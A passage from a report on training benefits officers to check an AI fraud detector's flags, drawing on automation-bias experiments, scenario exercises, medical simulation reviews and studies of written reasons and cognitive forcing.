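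*L*(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) × *L*(best) + (1/*e*) × *L*(none),

where *e* is about 2.718, so the two weights are roughly 0.63 and 0.37. If officers would make 30 errors without practice and 10 after the best possible set, they would make at most about 17 after the chosen one. The guarantee holds only if every case within a region calls for the same decision, and if people really do learn in the way the model assumes.

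The results with real people were less clear. Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, a worker could answer or press a button to let an AI answer instead. The AI was simulated and was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

Fifty workers first practised on nine chosen questions. After each one they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, and wrote down a rule about when to use the AI. Another 50 practised on examples chosen by an older method, and the last 50 had no practice. On the 15 test questions, only the workers without practice could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

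The score, out of 100, measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. Workers who had practised on the chosen questions averaged 58.2, and those with no practice averaged 57.6. Practice helped workers recognise questions they could answer themselves, and they scored 67.6 on those, against 57.6 for the unpractised workers. But on questions they handed to the AI, they scored 50.7 against 57.8, because they more often handed over questions that it got wrong. The unpractised workers' view of the AI's answers probably explains some of that gap.

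Half of the 50 workers had drawn the right lessons. Of the rest, 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or were about the wrong feature. One concluded that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. A trainer therefore can't assume that people have learned what a case was meant to teach. Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 and those with inaccurate ones 53.5, but the right lesson may not have caused the higher score, since an attentive worker would both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

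Mozannar, Lee and colleagues later gave people rules to learn in a practice session, instead of asking them to work out the rules themselves (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). To produce the rules, software searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in a sentence.

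They tested this with real AI models on two tasks. When people spotted traffic lights in poor-quality pictures taken from a car, the session improved their accuracy by 5.2% compared with no session. When they answered multiple-choice exam questions, it had no effect. Showing people the recommendations about when to use the AI, without the practice session, made their exam answers worse. It isn't obvious which task a benefit claim resembles more. An officer can see a double-entered wage on the page, like a traffic light in a picture, but "claims with an unusual work history" might be as hard to recognise as a type of exam question that the AI tends to get wrong.

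An agency can borrow another of the method's ideas without any software. The method ranks regions by how many errors a new rule would prevent compared with what people already do, not by how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 30 claims a month because it misreads handwritten payslips, and 20 because of double-entered wages. If officers already correct 28 of the first group and only 5 of the second, practice on handwritten payslips can prevent at most 2 errors a month, while practice on double entries can prevent up to 15. The agency should start with the double entries, although the detector makes fewer of those mistakes.

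### How much weight these experiments can bear

The Berlin results rest on few people. The figures of 80% and 18.2% for the first missed fault seem to represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. The finding of no difference in commission errors is even weaker evidence, because a test with 23 students could easily fail to detect a fall from 80% to 60%. In the experiment with 88 students, one more error among those who had experienced an earlier failure would have made the difference statistically non-significant by the same test.

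The main findings are more believable because they recur. In the Berlin studies, practice with one type of failure changed how participants checked for that type, and in the experiment with a week's gap it again gave little protection against the other type. However, much of this work comes from one laboratory and uses similar simulations.

The participants in Berlin were also unlike most caseworkers. They were engineering students in their twenties, and those in the larger experiment had shown that they could diagnose faults without the aid. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, the readings always plainly contradicted it. An officer can learn from a wrong flag only if she knows how to assess a claim by herself, so a new recruit should learn that first. Even then, the file may leave room for doubt, and the practice case will teach her less clearly than one in which the nitrogen flow is far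 too low.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether practice makes people reject correct outputs. The Berlin researchers measured checking, trust, omission errors and commission errors, but they did not report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. Students who checked more would probably have had no reason to reject one, because the readings would have confirmed it. The same wariness could easily lead an officer with an ambiguous file to override a correct output.

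Badly chosen cases can also teach too much trust, as the worker who thought the AI was good at "people" shows. Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone who fabricated the AI's outputs in the practice cases could train workers to rely on it whenever that person wanted them to. A software supplier can have a similar effect without fabricating anything, by leaving out the cases on which its product does badly. The agency should therefore choose the practice cases itself, from decisions it later reversed.

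### Choosing the practice files

Bahner and colleagues advise that training should include failures of every function an automated system performs. The benefits agency could begin by listing its fraud detector's functions, which are selecting claims to flag, giving a reason, calculating a sum and recommending an action. The detector can get any of these wrong while getting the others right. The files below are invented.

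| What fails | Practice file | What the officer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not notice a problem | The wage flag is correct, but the rent support still uses an old address | Deal with the flag, then correct the rent |
| The flag is wrong | An employer entered March's wages twice | Clear the claimant |
| The sum is wrong | The claimant did not declare a job, but the system counts six months of wages and the payslips show two | Confirm the flag and correct the sum |
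| The recommended action is wrong | The overpayment is real, but the claimant has just lost her home | Consider whether to recover the money at all |

Officers who practised only on cases where wages were entered twice might get very good at clearing claimants but keep accepting whatever sum the system calculated. In the last file, officers also have to consider who may decide, which they can practise more fully in exercises with roles and referrals.

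Training could sensibly start with two files for each type of failure. One wrong diagnosis was enough to change behaviour in the larger Berlin experiment, and two missed alarms were enough in the smaller one. The two files should differ in their surface details, because an officer who sees two double entries from the same supermarket may learn to distrust that supermarket instead of checking for double entries.

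Each wrong output also needs a very similar one that is right, for the same reason that Mozannar and colleagues showed people contrasting examples. The claim with an undeclared back payment, which looks like a double entry until you read the dates, could serve as the correct example here. After the pair, the trainer can ask the officer to write the rule in her own words, and correct it if she has written "ignore flags about wages".

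With four types of failure and two files for each, the agency needs eight files with a wrong output. If it mixes these with 32 files in which the system is entirely right, including the near twins, one file in five contains an error, the same proportion as in the Berlin training. If the system is wrong in only one case in 50, officers would have to review 400 files to meet eight errors at the natural rate, and few agencies have time for that. Agencies will therefore have to make errors more common in training than in real work. They should tell officers so, because otherwise someone who has just found eight mistakes in 40 files will expect to find about as many in next week's queue.

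If all the double entries come first, the officer will be looking for them by the third file. It is better to scatter the failures among correct outputs and discuss them only at the end of a batch, as the Berlin researchers did after each 20-minute unit. The officer should write down what she finds in each file as she goes, so that the trainer can compare her notes with the known answers and show her the old address she missed.

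## Running scenario exercises

Practice files teach an officer to find what the system got wrong. They prepare her less well for a claim that the system got right but that isn't hers to decide, or for one where she has found the problem and her manager wants the claim closed by noon. In a scenario exercise, the claim develops while she works on it, other people phone her, and she has to decide whether to keep it or pass it on.

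### Writing the case file

A scenario should rehearse one decision that officers get wrong, or one where a mistake would do serious harm. Trainers can find candidates among cases that came back to the agency, such as claims that a tribunal reopened because the officer had no power to decide them. In an invented example, an agency discovers that its officers sometimes demand repayment from people who do not manage their own benefits. Under its rules, such claims go to the safeguarding team, and payments continue until the team replies.

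The trainer writes a file for a claimant, Ms Doyle. The system has flagged her because a supermarket reported four months of wages she did not declare. The system recommends stopping her payments and reclaiming £1,840. The payslips match the supermarket's records, the sum is below the £5,000 limit, and no document looks altered. An officer who has worked through the practice files will look for a double entry, find none and correctly conclude that the flag is right.

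The trigger for referral is in the sixth of nine documents, a 14-month-old letter in which Ms Doyle's brother confirms that he has managed her benefits since her stroke. He may have forgotten to report the job or may be keeping the money, and Ms Doyle may not know about either. A demand for repayment would go to his address. The safeguarding team can arrange to speak to her alone, which the officer has no power to do.

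Anyone who reads the whole file should be able to find the trigger, and the rule should clearly cover it. Two experienced colleagues can check this by working through the file without knowing its purpose. If they disagree about whether the letter requires a referral, the agency should rewrite the rule before testing anyone on it.

### A deadline and a manager who objects

The officer has 20 minutes to review two routine claims and then Ms Doyle's. The routine claims carry correct flags, so the officer starts Ms Doyle's claim expecting the system to be right, as it usually is. Dratsch's experiment with radiologists began similarly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

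The deadline should be tight but possible. If the two colleagues who tried the files needed 15 minutes, 20 is reasonable. With 10 minutes, the exercise would mostly measure how fast people read.

Someone from another team plays the manager and follows a script. After eight minutes he phones and asks the officer to close the Doyle claim by noon. If she mentions safeguarding, he replies that the payslips are clear and there is nothing to refer. If she persists, he says that safeguarding takes three weeks and offers to take responsibility. If she still wants to refer the claim, he gives way. With a fixed script, every officer faces the same resistance, however forceful the actor is by nature.

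The agency's rule also has to bar managers from waiving the referral. Otherwise, the exercise could punish an officer for following a manager's legitimate instruction to skip it.

The brother phones after 14 minutes. He apologises about the wages and offers to repay everything today if she closes the matter. The offer is tempting because the agency would get its money and the manager would get his closed claim.

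The officer works in a training copy of the software, so nothing she does affects a real payment. An observer writes down what she does and when, and answers only questions that a colleague at the next desk might answer. If the officer misses a document, the observer doesn't hint at it.

### The score sheet and the usual wrong turns

Before the exercise starts, the trainer lists the actions the observer will look for. An observer who decides afterwards what counts as good performance may give credit for a confident telephone manner, or excuse a wrong decision because the officer explained it well.

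| Action | Mark it if the officer | Typical wrong turn |
|---|---|---|
| Check the flag | Notes which months the payslips cover | Accepts the system's total without opening them |
| Find the trigger | Mentions the brother's letter before acting on the claim | Stops reading once the wages match |
| Stay within the limit | Neither confirms nor clears the flag | Confirms it because it is right |
| Choose the recipient | Sends the claim to safeguarding | Sends it to the fraud investigators |
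| Protect the claimant | Leaves the payments running | Stops them until safeguarding replies |
| Keep to the referral | Repeats it after the manager's second objection | Lets him take responsibility |
| Hand over the case | Attaches the letter and payslips and states the question | Forwards the flag without explanation |

It is better for the agency to require officers to get certain lines on the list right, here the limit and the payments, than to add up the marks. If the marks were added up, an officer who did everything except leave the payments running would score six out of seven, even though Ms Doyle would be unable to pay her rent.

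An officer who confirms the flag because it is correct probably makes the most instructive mistake, since she has checked the evidence properly but still exceeded her authority.

Sending the claim to the investigators is a subtler mistake. The officer has noticed something suspicious about the brother and suspects fraud. But an investigator would look into the money, and nobody would check whether Ms Doyle was safe.

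### The debriefing

The trainer first asks the officer what was in the file, then shows her the score sheet. Her answer helps explain a missed referral. If she doesn't remember the letter, she needs a routine for reading every document. If she remembers it but didn't see why it mattered, she needs to learn the rule. If she knew the rule but gave in on the phone, she should practise the call, because more reading won't help.

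She can do so immediately by repeating the last five minutes with the same manager and objections. It may help to prepare a sentence, such as "I can't decide this one, and neither can you, so it goes to safeguarding today." The trainer should also ask what would have made the referral easier. If several officers say they didn't know how to reach the safeguarding team, the agency has found a problem that training can't fix.

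Each run takes 20 minutes, and the debriefing takes about as long. Both involve three people: the officer, an actor, and an observer who also leads the debriefing. Each scenario therefore takes about two hours of staff time, and four would take about eight hours for each officer trained. An agency is therefore unlikely to write dozens of scenarios and should choose them with care.

### Scenarios in which no referral is due

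A set of scenarios needs controls, in which the system is right and officers should decide the claim themselves. If every scenario resembled Ms Doyle's, officers could get the main decision right each time by referring the claim without reading it. They would also learn to assume that a manager who presses them to close a case is always wrong.

| Scenario | Is the flag right? | Is a referral due? | What the officer should do |
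|---|---|---|---|
| The brother manages Ms Doyle's benefits | Yes | Yes | Refer the claim without confirming the flag |
| The brother's letter says only that he drives her to appointments | Yes | No | Confirm the flag and consider whether to recover the money |
| An employer entered March's wages twice, and the claimant is 17 | No | Yes | Refer the claim without clearing the flag |
| An employer entered March's wages twice, and the claimant is 40 | No | No | Clear the claimant |

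An officer who refers all four cases now makes the right decision in only two, as does one who refers none. She also can't do well by treating "the system is wrong" and "I must refer this" as the same thing, because they don't always occur together in these cases. The 17-year-old's claim is hard for that reason. The officer can see that the flag is wrong and would like to clear it, but her agency sends all claims by minors to safeguarding.

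The manager should also call during the control scenarios. When the brother only drives Ms Doyle to appointments, the manager is right that the claim needs no referral, and an officer who argues with him has misread the letter. In another version, the manager could urge the officer to send a simple claim to safeguarding "to be on the safe side", and the officer would have to explain why she can decide it herself.

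Needless referrals soon become expensive. Suppose 10 of the 200 flags in a month call for a referral and each referral costs £60, as in the earlier example. An officer who has learned always to object would also refer the other 190, which would add £11,400 a month and delay help for the claimants who need the safeguarding team.

### What simulation has achieved in medicine

Researchers often evaluate training at four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently afterwards, and whether the organisation gets better results. Medicine has by far the most evidence. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies, with 35,226 trainees in total, that compared simulation training with no training. Two-thirds of the studies tested a single group before and after training, which exaggerates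 the effect of training if people were improving anyway. The table below therefore uses only the randomised trials.

*Comparative effectiveness of technology-enhanced simulation versus other instructional methods* (Cook, Brydges and colleagues, 2012) was a harder test of simulation because its 92 studies compared it with other kinds of teaching. The last column comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014), which combined 20 studies of team training in acute hospital care.

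The numbers are effect sizes, except for one satisfaction score. An effect of 0.5 means that trained people did better by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Researchers usually call 0.5 moderate and 0.8 or more large. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Simulation against no training | Simulation against other teaching | Team training in hospitals |
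|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Not covered | 0.59 (0.36 to 0.81) | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Knowledge | 0.63 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.43) | 1.05 |
| Behaviour, excluding speed | 0.85 | 0.77 (−0.13 to 1.66) | 1.25 |
| Results for patients | 0.37 | 0.36 (−0.06 to 0.78) | Insufficient evidence |

Simulation training clearly produces better results than no training, including for patients, although the estimate for patients rests on only 14 randomised trials. When simulation was compared with other teaching, its effect on trainees' satisfaction was about twice its effect on their knowledge. The estimated effects on behaviour and patients in that comparison are encouraging, but they come from 11 and 9 studies respectively, and their confidence intervals include zero. An agency that replaced a lecture with scenarios could expect more satisfied officers and somewhat better test scores, but it would have to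 check for itself whether officers referred more of the right cases.

Much of this training also had little in common with Ms Doyle's claim. Of the 609 studies, 158 covered keyhole surgery, 87 covered resuscitation, and 33 covered communication and team skills. Cook and colleagues looked for training that used equipment such as mannequins and virtual-reality simulators, and left out exercises in which actors played patients, so they would also have left out an exercise with a paper file and a colleague playing a manager.

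The studies usually tested people on the simulator they had trained on, and only 14% of the measures of task performance used a different one. In two of the few studies where trainees did worse after simulation, they had practised one procedure and were tested on another. An officer who has rehearsed the stroke case may not recognise a 17-year-old's claim as the same kind of problem, which is another reason to vary the scenarios.

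The review gives trainers less guidance about design. Training spread over more than one day tended to have larger effects, but the difference was rarely statistically significant. Unexpectedly, simulations with a lot of feedback often had smaller effects than those with little. This comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result, and it would be rash to drop the debriefing on this evidence.

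Results can also vary from place to place in ways that an average doesn't show. *Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Teaching Methods in Learning Obstetric Emergencies Among Healthcare Students* combined seven studies with 333 students and found a large average effect on knowledge, 0.84. But the expected effect in a new setting ranged from −0.36 to 2.05, so the next school to try simulation-based teaching might see no benefit. The review also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

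In the second Cape Town trial, acting out the call to a doctor did not clearly lead nurses to call for help more often, though their two hours of training may not have been enough.

Some organisations save money with a tabletop exercise, in which a group talks through an imaginary case. This needs no actor or software and works well for finding gaps in a rule, but it is a weaker test of the individual officer. Once someone has read the brother's letter aloud, nearly everyone at the table will say they would refer the claim, including those who would never have reached the sixth document. The reviews of medical simulation do not show how much such discussions achieve, because they covered training with simulators, models and similar equipment.

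### Teaching crews to speak up

Crew resource management began in aviation after accidents in which the crew's teamwork failed. The US Navy's version teaches seven skills, including decision making, communication and assertiveness. The officer needs assertiveness when her manager tells her to forget about safeguarding.

O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, examined the Navy's training at several levels. Every naval aviator takes a refresher each year, and an instructor assesses their crew resource management skills in a real or simulated flight. Across 51,570 survey responses, aviators' average agreement that their unit's programme was improving performance and safety was 4.1 out of 5, and about 83% agreed or strongly agreed.

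That result may not show strong approval, because 85.3% of answers across all the survey's questions were just as favourable. The aviators may have been agreeing with most of what they read. An agency that asks its officers to rate an exercise should include other questions for comparison, or it won't know whether four out of five is a good score.

The aviators knew the material and had positive attitudes towards it, but O'Connor and colleagues found no good evidence that the training affected the rate of mishaps, which they tracked from 1997 to 2007. Of two earlier studies of the Navy's programme, one reported fewer mishaps caused by aircrew error and the other found no effect.

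Every aviator receives the training, so there was no untrained group whose rate could be compared. To create one, the Navy would have had to withhold training from some squadrons, which O'Connor and colleagues considered unethical. A benefits agency could make the comparison more easily. It can rarely train everyone in the same week, so it could compare the officers trained first with those still waiting.

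Other research on crew training often does not measure its effect on accidents or clinical outcomes. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 studies and analysed reactions, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, but not accidents. *Transformation of Teamwork and Leadership into Obstetric Safety Culture* reports that maternity staff had better attitudes and that their confidence in handling conflict lasted three months, but it leaves clinical outcomes to later studies.

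*The surprising costs of on-site surgical team CRM training* cites a more hopeful example, an intensive-care programme that reduced complications and deaths. That programme introduced safety checklists along with the training, so either could have caused the improvement. The agency might get a similar benefit from adding the question "Does someone else manage this claimant's benefits?" to the screen where officers confirm a flag.

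Training the junior person to object may also address only half the problem. O'Connor and colleagues mention a survey of 272 US Navy divers in which junior divers were more willing to speak up than senior ones. If the officers in an agency are already willing to object, their managers may need the exercise more. A manager who plays the officer while someone else presses him to close the claim may be slower to press his own staff.

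### Patriot and Aegis

Drills can shape how people treat a machine, as two American missile-defence systems illustrate. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, classify them as hostile or not, and can either fire without human input or leave that decision to a person.

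The Army favoured speed, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics later said that its training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified friendly aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was waiting for human approval, and an operator confirmed the wrong identification.

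The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and a training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew reported a descending military aircraft even though the system had correctly shown a climbing civilian one.

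The crew was fighting Iranian ships and had warnings of an attack, so they may have read the screen to fit what they expected. The Berlin students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow made a similar mistake, though in their case the aid's own diagnosis misled them.

The comparison cannot show that Army training produced too much trust and Navy training too little. The disasters happened 15 years apart in different wars, and a later review of Patriot also blamed its displays, software and operating rules. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down, so it doesn't show what the Vincennes crew had learned.

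The two cases are still useful to anyone designing an exercise. Officers who only rehearse confirming flags quickly may confirm a wrong one when it matters, while those who only rehearse finding the system's mistakes may fail to take in a correct output that contradicts what they expect. To address the second danger, a trainer could add a control scenario in which a colleague tells the officer beforehand that the claimant is honest, and the payslips then show that the flag is right.

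### Exercises that include an AI

Medical educators have begun to include AI in scenario exercises. In the pilot in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, the students who could not tell helpful from harmful AI influence had first heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot.

The students became more accurate overall after using the chatbot, and those who had done worst beforehand improved the most. Among those whose accuracy changed, more than a quarter got worse.

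The pilot compared each student's answers before and after using the chatbot, so, like the Lahore trials, it could not show whether the training made anyone better at resisting bad advice. The paper recommends combining coursework, practice on cases and a teacher-led debriefing, which is sensible, but the pilot did not test this combination against anything else.

Other researchers have planted errors, though mainly to see how easily people are misled. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a randomised trial in which Teng and colleagues exposed 111 medical students to plausible-sounding errors to measure their susceptibility to misinformation from a language model. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice as part of doctors'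 training, but reports no trial of them.

All these trainees were doing or preparing for clinical work, and the crews flew aircraft or operated weapons. None of the studies trained benefits officers, or other reviewers of administrative decisions, with scenarios and then checked their real cases. The evidence from medicine makes it reasonable to expect officers to learn what they rehearse, but we can only guess whether they would then refer a claim like Ms Doyle's on a busy day with a manager on the phone.

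Using a language model may reduce the work of producing the files. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases that a language model had helped to create and reviewers had checked. More advanced residents seemed much less prone to automation bias, although 20 people are too few to say how much less. An agency could use a language model to draft a dozen versions of Ms Doyle's file, with different jobs, sums and relatives. Someone who knows the rules would then have to read every version, because a small change in the brother's letter determines whether the claim needs a referral.

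## What written reasons and decision records achieve

In a scenario exercise, an observer records which documents an officer opened and why she referred a claim. In everyday work, no one observes her, so her own notes are usually all that anyone can check later.

Writing down the reasons for a decision may make an officer think before deciding. It also lets a colleague, a tribunal or the claimant check the decision afterwards. A large number of records can show a pattern that no single file reveals, such as an employer whose wages the AI system keeps misreading.

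A record that serves one purpose can fail at another. A reason written after the decision may satisfy a tribunal, but it comes too late to make the officer think the decision through. A tick box is easy to count but gives a tribunal almost nothing to examine.

### Six lines for each claim

A minimal record needs six entries: the officer's own view, the system's output, the evidence she consulted, her decision, her reason, and whether she referred the claim. In an invented example, a bakery enters Mr Hale's March wages twice, so its records show £1,260 when he declared £630. The system flags him and recommends stopping his payments and reclaiming £400.

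| | Bad record | Good record |
|---|---|---|
| Own view, before seeing the output | Agree | He earned £630 in March, as he declared, so he owes nothing. Fairly sure |
| System output | Flag | £630 of undeclared wages; stop payments and reclaim £400 |
| Evidence consulted | Whole file | March payslip, bank statements for March and April, bakery's wage record |
| Decision | Confirmed | Flag cleared, payments continue |
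| Reason | "All evidence considered. Recommendation is appropriate." | Both wage entries have the same payslip number, and the bank statements show one payment |
| Referral | N/A | Not needed: under £5,000, no document looks altered, and he is 41 and manages his own benefits |

The stock phrase in the bad record would fit any claim in the queue, so it doesn't explain the decision about Mr Hale or show that the officer opened his file. A supervisor can test for this by pasting the reason into the next claim and checking whether it still makes sense.

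The good record names facts that a colleague can check, so it is useful even if the officer was wrong. If the April statement showed a second payment from the bakery, a colleague who checked it would find the mistake within a minute.

Software can fill in the system's output and the time of each entry, so the officer has less to type. It is harder to get her independent view for the first line. If she reviews only flagged claims, she knows the system has flagged each one, so her view is never fully independent. The agency can still hide the system's reason, sum and recommended action until she has written her own, and it can mix some unflagged claims into her queue.

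### Writing reasons before deciding

Judges sometimes change their minds because a decision "won't write", meaning that they try to set out the reasons for it and fail. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing reasons first changes what judges decide. The details below come from the version in Liu's dissertation.

The 145 participants were serving Chinese judges on a training course in Hangzhou. They read about a woman who had been robbed by three men on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter. Some also read that she was an official and the stolen money came from a bribe. The bribe was legally irrelevant, since a separate trial would deal with it, but it gave them a reason to dislike her.

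Some judges decided straight away, some had to write their reasons first, and others had to wait one minute before continuing. The table gives the average sentence in years.

| | Read about the bribe | Did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided straight away | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Waited one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons removed about three-quarters of the difference, but the groups were small: the two that decided immediately had 24 and 27 judges. The published article's abstract calls the reduction significant, but in the dissertation it is significant only at the looser 10% level. The equivalent result for the one-minute wait narrowly misses that level.

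Waiting worked about as well as writing reasons, which suggests that the benefit comes from taking time rather than from writing. An agency that only wanted its officers to think could therefore disable the "confirm" button for a minute, but this would leave no record for others to read.

Writing reasons apparently made an irrelevant fact matter less to the judges' decisions. The judges who wrote reasons were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 64.4% against 71.6% for those who decided straight away, so a manager who judged the procedure by confidence would have dropped it.

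In another case, a man had stolen from his co-workers, and some judges learned that he had recently served a sentence for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Knowing this added roughly a year to the average sentence whether or not the judges wrote their reasons first, so writing did not simply make them more lenient.

Who writes the reasons also seems to matter. Liu's published article includes an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of their reasons, much as some judges leave opinions to their clerks, and this reinforced their bias. Agencies may be tempted to have a language model draft an officer's reasons. Liu did not test that, but if the software writes a fluent justification for whatever decision the officer selects, she loses the chance to discover, while writing, that she can't justify it.

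The extra time needed to write reasons is manageable. Judges who wrote reasons spent 322 seconds on the robbery case, compared with 206 for those who decided straight away. If the officer also needed about two more minutes for each of her 200 flags, she would spend an extra six and a half hours a month.

### Whether reasons help against a machine's advice

The judges were resisting their own dislike of a defendant, while the officer has to resist a recommendation. Giving reasons may not work equally well against every bias. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) ran survey experiments on a nationally representative sample of citizens. They compared giving reasons with a simple cost-benefit analysis, in which people set out a policy's gains and losses.

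Giving reasons had almost no effect on partisan bias, the tendency to support a policy because one's own party proposed it. Cost-benefit analysis reduced that bias. Giving reasons was somewhat more effective against people's tendency to ignore the size of a benefit or cost.

Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure works only if it disrupts the thinking that produces the bias. They expect cost-benefit analysis to work better where the bias distorts how people weigh evidence. An officer who accepts a flag because it came from the system is judging a claim by its source, as the partisans did. If the comparison holds, an empty box marked "reason" will do little to prevent this, and the line where she must list the evidence may help more. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments was checking an automated recommendation.

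The wording of the question could help too. Liu cites an experiment from 2000 in which car experts who had to discuss opposing reasons were less swayed by a price they had already seen. The system's figure for the sum to be reclaimed could sway the officer in the same way, as the grade of 5 swayed the Greek teachers. The record could therefore include the question, "What in the file counts against this decision?" In Mr Hale's case, the officer would have to mention and explain the bakery's second entry.

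### Recording a view before seeing the output

The officer has to enter her own answer on the first line of the record before she sees the AI's recommendation. Researchers call this requirement cognitive forcing. The argument for it is that someone who has already read the payslips and reached an answer should be harder to mislead.

An earlier paper, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reported that physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Buçinca and colleagues concluded in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing with an AI that was breaking down and expected the same result.

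The study had 48 participants, described as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. According to the instructions, the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. During the study, it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

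Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The other half listened first, gave an answer and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Average accuracy across all participants fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have scored 50%. In the last block, people who saw the AI's answer first got 64.6% right, and those who judged first got 52.1% right.

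When people classified the sounds before seeing the AI's answer, their first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI's performance declined. They lost accuracy afterwards, when they saw the AI's answer and gave up correct answers of their own.

Over the whole experiment, the two groups were about equally accurate, although their results changed differently from block to block. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the last block, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 27 points worse for judging first to 2 points better. The gap in that block could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that judging first is harmful, but a large benefit in that block is unlikely.

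Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Whenever they disagreed with the AI, they had to doubt either themselves or a system with a reported accuracy of 96%, and the study did not show them the correct answers.

That may also explain why earlier results were better. Recording a view first makes people look at the evidence, so it should help against weak automation bias. It offers less protection against the strong kind, in which people see the contrary evidence and still follow the machine. An officer who lacks confidence in her reading of a payslip needs feedback on practice files more than she needs another documentation requirement.

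Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI was failing, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer didn't help here either. Of the 24 people who did so, 8 noticed the decline, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the AI's answer first.

The experiment was a severe test. Participants worked with isolated sounds, had no other information about the patient, and had not been trained to oversee a failing system. The AI also went from mostly right to always wrong within 40 cases. A fraud detector is unlikely to fail so completely, though a faulty update could cause a similar failure on one kind of claim.

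An agency can still ask for the officer's view first, but it should record any change she makes to it. If her view differs from the system's output, the agency could require her to name the document that settles the question, whichever side she takes. If no document settles it, the claim could go to a colleague who sees the file but not the recommendation. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study did best where the AI was wrong when they saw its sources but not its verdict. This gives the arrangement some support, but neither experiment tested it.

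Schlicker and colleagues add that making independent judgements takes extra time but may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. That would be a reason to keep the first line of the record even if it didn't improve today's decisions.

### Reasons that someone else will read

People may take more care over a decision if they expect to explain it to someone. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, treat this accountability as a benefit separate from the act of writing. The evidence is mixed. Liu cites a 1998 study in which people who had to state their reasons were less affected by irrelevant emotions, which the researchers attributed to accountability. Liu also cites a 2004 study that found no such consistent benefit.

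In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, which did involve an automated aid, the reminder of legal responsibility made no significant difference.

A large trial in American primary care was more successful. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds that antibiotics cannot cure. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that courses may have little effect on such prescribing because many doctors already know the guidelines. Meeker, Linder and colleagues therefore tried to influence doctors at the moment of decision (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016).

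Researchers randomly assigned whole medical practices to receive up to three measures for 18 months. One, called "accountable justification", was a prompt in the electronic health record that asked doctors prescribing an antibiotic for certain illnesses to write down why. Another suggested alternative treatments, and the third compared each doctor's prescribing with that of the best performers.

By the end, doctors who had to write justifications were prescribing antibiotics inappropriately in 6.1% of cases, compared with about 14% in the control practices, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*. The outcome was what doctors prescribed to real patients in their ordinary work, not what they knew or how they felt.

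The effect faded after the prompts stopped. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, checked the practices again 12 months later. The inappropriate prescribing rate among doctors who had written justifications had risen to 10.2%, while the rate in control practices had fallen to about 12%. The gap between the groups had shrunk from roughly 8 percentage points to less than 2 and was no longer statistically significant.

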